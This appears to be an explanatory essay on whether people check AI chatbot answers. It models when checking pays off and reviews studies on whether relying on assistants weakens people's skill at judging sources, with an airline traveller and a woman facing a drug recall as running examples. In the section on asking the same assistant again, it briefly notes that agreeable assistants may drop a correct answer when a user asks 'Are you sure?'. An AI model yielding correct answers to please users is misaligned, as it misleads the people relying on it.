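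The 42 per cent may still be too high because, as Arguedas points out, people forget what they did or give the answer that sounds better. When He and Liu recorded people's clicks instead of asking about them, most participants opened no sources, though they were writing an essay, not following the news. Among people who do click through from a chatbot, The Decoder reports that 44 per cent do it to verify facts and 43 per cent to check the source. Both shares are far higher than among people who click through from search engines or social media.

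In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026, 35 per cent of US adults said they got news from chatbots at least rarely. Of these, 57 per cent said they encountered inaccurate information there at least sometimes (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*).

The survey shows that most of these users don't think chatbots are infallible, which is at least a reason to check. It can't measure how often chatbots are wrong or how good people are at noticing. Suppose two users each get ten false answers in 100. One spots eight of them and reports seeing inaccuracies, while the other spots none and reports that all is well. A third user gets only true answers but wrongly disbelieves five, so she reports inaccuracies too.

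### When a check is worth making

Suppose an American traveller asks an assistant which of a city's two airports her flight leaves from. If she goes to the wrong one, she will have to buy a new ticket for $500. She could spend five minutes searching the web to check, which costs her $2.50 if her time is worth $30 an hour. The average gain from checking is

gain = [(1 − *r*)*d* − *rf*]*L* − *c*

where *r* is the assistant's reliability, *d* is the chance that the check corrects a wrong answer, *f* is the chance that it overturns a right one, *L* is the loss from an error, and *c* is the cost of checking.

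Suppose *r* is 0.95 and *d* is 0.8. Out of 1,000 answers like this one, 50 are wrong, and checking corrects 40 of them. If *f* is 0.01, checking also turns about 10 of the 950 right answers into wrong ones. She gains an average of $15.25 per answer, or $12.75 after subtracting the cost of her time. But if *f* is 0.05, checking turns about 48 right answers into wrong ones, which is more than it corrects, and she loses an average of $6.25 per answer, including the cost of her time.

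That second check does harm, even though it catches four errors out of five and overturns only one right answer in 20, because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Even if checking took no time, it would help only if it were more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. This threshold rises with the assistant's accuracy, from three times for an assistant that is right 75 per cent of the time to 49 times for one that is right 98 per cent of the time.

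Whether to check also depends on the stakes. With *f* at 0.01, five minutes of checking is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $82, so someone settling a small bet over a football score can skip it.

We know little about *d* and *f* in ordinary life, but the experiment by Warren and colleagues gives a rough idea. Participants turned down 64 per cent of wrong verdicts and 27 per cent of right ones. If the traveller's check were like that, and she went to the other airport whenever it made her doubt the answer, checking would lose her about $115 on average. But the comparison is unfair, because half of the verdicts in the experiment were wrong, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than she has. Participants who turned down a verdict were also choosing to "do more research" rather than to accept the opposite verdict.

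Suppose the traveller uses that option and phones the airline when she has doubts, which takes another $5 of her time and settles the matter. With the same poor check, she now gains about $12 on average instead of losing $115, because a false alarm leads to a phone call rather than a lost flight. So a rough check can justify looking further even when it is too unreliable to justify changing one's mind. If a web search contradicts what the assistant told the woman about her tablets, she should call the pharmacist before believing either.

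### Checking on a worse web

A degraded web makes searching a worse check. It lowers *d* because pages that repeat a falsehood seem to confirm a wrong answer. People who searched online to check false news articles sometimes believed them more afterwards. It also raises *f* because more pages contradict the right answers, and because a user who has heard a lot about forgeries may reject a genuine notice. The table uses illustrative values of *d* and *f* to show how much this could matter to the traveller if the assistant is still right 95 per cent of the time and every check takes five minutes.

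| How she checks | *d* | *f* | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The airline's own site | 0.98 | 0.002 | $21.05 |
| Search, few misleading pages | 0.80 | 0.01 | $12.75 |
| Search, more misleading pages | 0.80 | 0.05 | −$6.25 |
| Search, many misleading pages | 0.50 | 0.10 | −$37.50 |

If the assistant searches the same web, its own reliability may fall as well, which makes checking more attractive. If it is now right only 75 per cent of the time, even the poor check in the last row gains her $22.50, because there are more errors to catch. But if misleading pages caused those errors, her search will probably turn up the same pages. If that cuts *d* to 0.2, she is back to losing $15. More searching won't fix this, so she needs a source that the forgers can't easily reach, such as the airline's site, if she types in the address herself, or the phone number on her ticket.

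Checking an answer with a second AI system carries a similar risk, because people tend to follow the second system even when it is wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, participants rated their trust in each headline on a five-point scale before and after asking a chatbot about it. Trust in true headlines rose by about one point when the chatbot correctly called them true, and fell by about the same amount when it wrongly called them false.

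In these experiments, wrong verdicts raised trust in false headlines less than they lowered trust in true ones. When the chatbot called a false headline true, trust in that headline rose by only 0.45 points in one experiment and 0.27 in the other. Verdicts of "unverifiable" also usually lowered trust, although in one of the two experiments they slightly raised it for true headlines. A user who takes "I can't confirm this" to mean "this is false" therefore adds to *f* herself.

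### Asking the same assistant again

The quickest check is to ask the assistant again. Mike Caulfield, who teaches people how to verify what they read online, recommends asking it to take a second look at the evidence. This takes a few seconds, so it can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors, as long as it seldom overturns right answers. How often it does so depends on how the user asks. An assistant that tends to agree with people may abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" Asking for the evidence on each side, with a link for every point, doesn't hint at which answer the user wants. The second look may reveal that the assistant misread a page, but it won't help much if the only pages the assistant can find are forged.

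She can also ask the same question in a fresh conversation and see whether the answer changes. This is a simple version of Vardi and Sedoc's stability test, which in full produces what they call a "reliance certificate". Each certificate takes about 30 further queries, too many for a person to make by hand, but a program could run them in the background.

The certificate picks up things that a model's stated confidence doesn't. Vardi and Sedoc asked whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 tickets for a 1,000-seat one. Two models gave their confidence as 100 per cent but changed their answers when the researchers repeated the question. Another model gave its confidence as only 45 per cent when asked whether Spanish or Russian is more useful to learn, yet its answer stayed the same throughout. The frequency of changes also varied greatly between models.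 When the researchers repeated or reworded the question, GPT-5.6 Sol changed 25 of 100 recommendations, while the small Llama 3.1 8B changed 81.

To decide what to check, a user could ask an assistant each question several times and see whether the answers differ. This won't catch every error, because an assistant may give the same false answer each time. Vardi and Sedoc cite earlier work in which researchers used disagreement between repeated answers to spot claims that a model might have made up.

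Suppose the traveller's assistant gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and that ten answers, including three of the wrong ones, change when she asks again. If she uses the check that misfires once in 20 times, she still loses money by checking everything. If she checks only the ten answers that changed, she gains about $100 on each, because nearly a third of them are wrong. She would lose about $18 on each of the other 90 by checking them. In practice, the benefit depends on how strongly changed answers are linked to error, which will vary with the assistant and the subject.

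The woman with the tablets doesn't need to be so selective, because the regulator's page is a far better check than a general search. She should open it even if two fresh conversations give her the same answer about the recall, since it takes a minute and a mistake could make her ill.

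## Does using assistants weaken people's ability to evaluate sources?

A woman who checks a regulator's page about her tablets is protected only if she can tell a genuine notice from a forged one, and she gets little practice at this if an assistant usually answers for her. Suppose she judges 80 notices in 100 correctly today, but only 70 after a year of using an assistant. Relying on it may have weakened her judgement, but forgeries may also have become harder to spot. If a neighbour who avoids assistants declined by the same amount, the assistant probably made no difference.

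To show that using assistants weakens people's ability to evaluate sources, researchers would have to test people without the assistant at the start and end of a long period, using sources they hadn't seen before. They would also need a comparison group that didn't use AI. Ideally, they would assign people to the groups at random, since people who choose to use assistants heavily may have been less careful to begin with.

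A poor score without the assistant can also have different causes. A teenager who has always asked an assistant may never have learned what a genuine notice looks like. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes this from deskilling, in which somebody stops practising a skill and gets worse at it. The woman may also still have her skill but not bother to use it. If so, a good reason to look closely would restore her score, whereas the teenager would need lessons.

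### A month of judging news with an assistant

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which followed 67 people, mostly in the United States, through three sessions two weeks apart. In each session, participants saw four headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, and judged which were real. They discussed each item with an assistant for up to nine exchanges and judged it again. Then they judged new items on their own. The assistant used GPT-4o and Google search, and the researchers had instructed it to persuade people of the right answer.

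People were about 21 points more accurate on average with the assistant's help. But when they judged new items alone straight afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while their accuracy on real items barely changed. This suggests that their discernment got worse. If they had simply become readier to call everything real, they would have become more accurate on the real items.

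The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting harm, because two weeks had passed since they last used the study's assistant. These were 6.8 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so people may have lost a good deal of skill or none. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness partly explains the larger decline in end-of-session judgments, since people seemed to recover some accuracy between sessions.

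The study had no group that judged the same news without AI, so the decline may have occurred because the items in week 4 were harder or because people became bored. Tiredness within a session could explain the decline only if it got worse from one session to the next, which is plausible for paid participants doing the same 40-minute task for the third time. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. If the people who stayed were unusual, the results may not apply to others.

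The study gives stronger evidence that a month of these conversations taught people no lasting skill than that they lost any. Yet 18 of the 67 participants moved from scepticism to confidence in the assistant, and one of the 18 reported by week 4 having learned from it to cross-check sources. People's sense of having learned is therefore a poor guide to whether they have.

The task was also narrower than judging sources. Participants saw a headline and a picture, much like a screenshot of a recall notice in a group chat. The study didn't measure whether they would think to look for the original or recognise a trustworthy publisher.

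### Which conversations went with better judgment

Rani and colleagues used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation, then compared the labels with people's accuracy on fake items. The correlations below are on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| What the assistant did | Accuracy with its help | Accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | 0.29 |
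| Asked how confident the person was | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Played devil's advocate | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation and higher accuracy afterwards, as we would expect if working out an answer is harder than being told it but teaches more. Pointing out flaws in the pictures was associated with slightly better results at both stages, though neither correlation was statistically significant.

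However, the correlation between guiding questions and accuracy was even higher, at 0.46, for the judgments people made *before* talking to the assistant in each session. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions had taught people something in earlier sessions. But the assistant may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task, because they gave it more to ask about. The researchers also tested 21 tactics, so about one would appear to matter by chance, and the result for guiding questions after the conversation only just reached significance. The result for asking about confidence is stronger, but it is also only a correlation, and an assistant might ask people how sure they are because they already sound unsure.

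### Having the skill and not using it

Cognitive offloading means giving a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. It can be sensible, as when a shopkeeper adds up a bill with a calculator. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for the less deliberate act of adopting an AI's answer without evaluating it.

Researchers gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult an assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. In the first experiment, people without an assistant solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80 per cent of the time. Having the assistant also raised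 people's confidence by almost 12 points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

By a simple calculation, people who used the assistant in the same way would do better than people working alone as long as it was right more than 36 per cent of the time. Most assistants easily exceed that on ordinary questions, so these figures don't show that using the assistant was a mistake. More worryingly, people did worse with a wrong answer than with no answer, so some of them must have missed a solution they could have found on their own.

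In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. The share of wrong AI answers that people rejected after consulting the assistant rose from 20 to 42 per cent. A few minutes of payment and feedback can't have taught people much arithmetic, so many of them must already have been able to spot the errors. But payment and feedback also raised accuracy on puzzles without the assistant, from 42 to 64 per cent, so people had been holding back effort on those puzzles too.

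Using assistants may also make people less willing to suspend judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and they haven't tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right. Someone with a usually reliable assistant often has good reason to stop saying "I don't know", but doing so is harmful on obscure questions where the assistant is guessing.

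Solving puzzles differs from judging sources, because a person can check a puzzle's answer by thinking but can't find out that way whether a drug is on a recall list. Ma, Yue and Li (2026), in *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education*, tested something closer to judging sources. They randomly assigned 96 students to use an assistant, a web search or both, told all of them to verify their answers, and tracked their eye movements. Students with only the assistant finished fastest and trusted their tool most, but they spent less of their time looking at evidence about sources and tried less often to check one source against another. Students with both tools checked most and scored highest on a similar task afterwards.

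This shows how the available tool affects checking, but it doesn't show a change in ability, because the students kept their tools for the second task. Some of the difference probably also comes from the study's design, since a student with only an assistant has less to compare. The result for students with both tools is encouraging because it suggests that having an assistant needn't stop people from checking, although these students, unlike the woman on the bus, were told to check.

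### Missing the practice

People may fail to learn a skill because an assistant does the work that would have taught it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz about the library, without AI. According to The Next Web, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

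The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Something similar may be true of sources. Someone who believes a forged notice and later finds the genuine one sees how the two differ, which they would not if an assistant had skipped the forgery without mentioning it.

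The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% |
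| Repeatedly had it find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

Those who asked for explanations scored about as well as people with no assistant. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may just have been more curious. Members of the last group were busy throughout and took the longest, an average of 31 minutes. They kept checking whether the code worked but relied on the assistant to find out why it failed.

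Melumad and Yun found in seven experiments that people gain shallower knowledge from language models than from web search, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants researched a topic and wrote advice about it for a friend. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that the difference remained even when both tools supplied identical facts. In one experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know how the writers had done their research rated the advice based on AI as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

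Yun, quoted by NMSU, explains that search makes people "pose queries, compare sources and synthesize", while a language model reduces this to reading one summary. If he is right, people who switch to assistants lose regular practice at comparing sources. But the experiments measured what people knew about the topic, not whether they had become worse at telling good sources from bad. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that participants received the same pay however good their advice was, so they had less reason to care about what they read than the woman with the tablets has.

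### Giving up sooner

In all these studies of learning, people with AI missed some practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also affects people's willingness to keep trying. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

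In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 74 per cent. This gap exaggerated the effect, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment and excluded people based on a test taken beforehand, the AI group solved 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

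The third experiment used reading comprehension, which is closer to evaluating a source. The AI group answered 76 per cent of the final questions correctly and skipped 8 per cent, compared with 89 per cent and 1 per cent for people who had worked alone. The AI group had used the assistant for only five questions, too few to weaken their reading ability, so the result must mostly reflect effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen an assistant finish a task in seconds, doing it themselves feels slower and harder. Some participants may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant. The researchers tested people immediately, so we don't know whether the effect wears off within the hour or builds up over months of daily use.

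Rani and colleagues cite Kosmyna and colleagues' 2025 study of essay writing for the idea of "cognitive debt", in which the more often people use AI, the more they rely on it and the less effort they put in. Liu and colleagues count the study among those whose small samples limit what they can show. Writing an essay also involves much more than deciding which sources to believe, so the study is weak evidence about that skill.

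### Whether experts lose what they had

The best evidence on losing an established skill comes from medicine, where AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

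The doctors may have been getting worse, but this was not a randomised trial. The later patients may have been healthier, or something else may have changed between the two periods.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres:

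| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Their rate stayed somewhat higher afterwards, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy, since some did only a few in the last period. So these doctors neither lost nor gained skill. The experienced doctors hardly changed.

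The two studies conflict less than they seem to. By a rough calculation, the uncertainty in the Norwegian figures allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish centres also used AI routinely, so a doctor there who did a colonoscopy without it may have been used to its help, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew that the AI was gone. Both results would make sense if the Polish doctors had stopped looking as hard without losing their skill, but neither study tested this.

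Doctors differ from people who read the news in how much practice they get. They do hundreds of colonoscopies, and the Norwegian doctors did plenty without the AI after it went away. The woman with the tablets may see two recall notices a year, so although she has less skill to lose, she has far fewer chances to regain it.

### Assistants that teach

Other research finds that AI helps people learn. *The calculator analogy* reports that in four large meta-analyses from 2025, using language models was generally associated with better achievement and somewhat better reasoning. One of the meta-analyses found smaller and more fragile effects on learners' autonomy. In *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomised trials, students who used personalised learning aids built on language models scored about half a standard deviation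 higher on tests of knowledge. But results varied so much between the 12 trials that a new one could easily find harm, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

These findings are compatible with the experiments on coding and fractions, because a tutor that sets questions gives students extra practice, while a general assistant that hands over answers takes practice away. Bastani and colleagues compared the two directly. Liu and colleagues report that secondary school students in that study who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but that a version designed to guide them towards the answer partly prevented the harm.

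Assistants should be able to help people judge sources better, because this is a skill people can learn. Rani and colleagues cite research in which lessons on common fallacies improved people's ability to spot fake news. An assistant could give such lessons, or show a user two notices and ask which is forged before explaining the difference. But a user who has just seen a post about her tablets and needs to know whether to take one tonight wouldn't want a lesson. If an assistant answered every urgent question with another question, its users would switch to one that didn't.

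A compromise is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, have reduced automatic acceptance of AI advice more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people assessing the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three such designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They did especially badly with the people who most need them, those who don't much enjoy thinking hard.

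A user can do this without any special design. Before reading the assistant's reply, the woman can look at the post and decide whether it is genuine. This takes a few seconds, keeps her in practice, and shows her how often she and the assistant disagree. It will improve her judgment only if she sometimes finds out who was right, so she still has to open the regulator's page now and then.

### Who runs the most risk

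The riskiest habit seems to be asking for a finished answer and moving on. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 61 per cent of AI users who mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, close to the 77 per cent for people who never had the assistant. The groups had scored similarly on the test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were simply worse at fractions. But people who had the assistant and ignored it solved 89 per cent. They did all the work themselves, just like the people without an assistant, so they were probably keener. Differences in keenness may also explain part of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

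Beginners have the most to lose because they haven't yet had the practice that an assistant replaces. But a person can be an expert in one subject and a beginner in another. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers with at least seven years' experience also scored lower on average if they had used AI, because the library was new to them. Someone who has read recall notices for decades may not know what a fraudulent pension offer looks like, and will learn little about it if an assistant always sorts the offers for her.

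The evidence on frequent users is harder to interpret. Shen and Tamkin cite surveys in which people who used AI often did worse on critical thinking. But people who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more in the first place. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants who consulted the assistant at least twice did enjoy effortful thinking less, and trusted AI more, than those who consulted it once or never, though the two groups did about equally well on a short intelligence test. The more frequent users also did worse when the assistant was wrong. In the group without payment or feedback, they solved 27 per cent of those puzzles, compared with 42 per cent for the other participants.

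A teenager who has always asked an assistant is both a beginner and a frequent user, and a study that measured only decline would miss the harm to her. If she judged 55 of 100 notices correctly at both the start and the end of the year, the study would record no change. Only a comparison with teenagers who had learned to judge notices for themselves could show what she had failed to learn.
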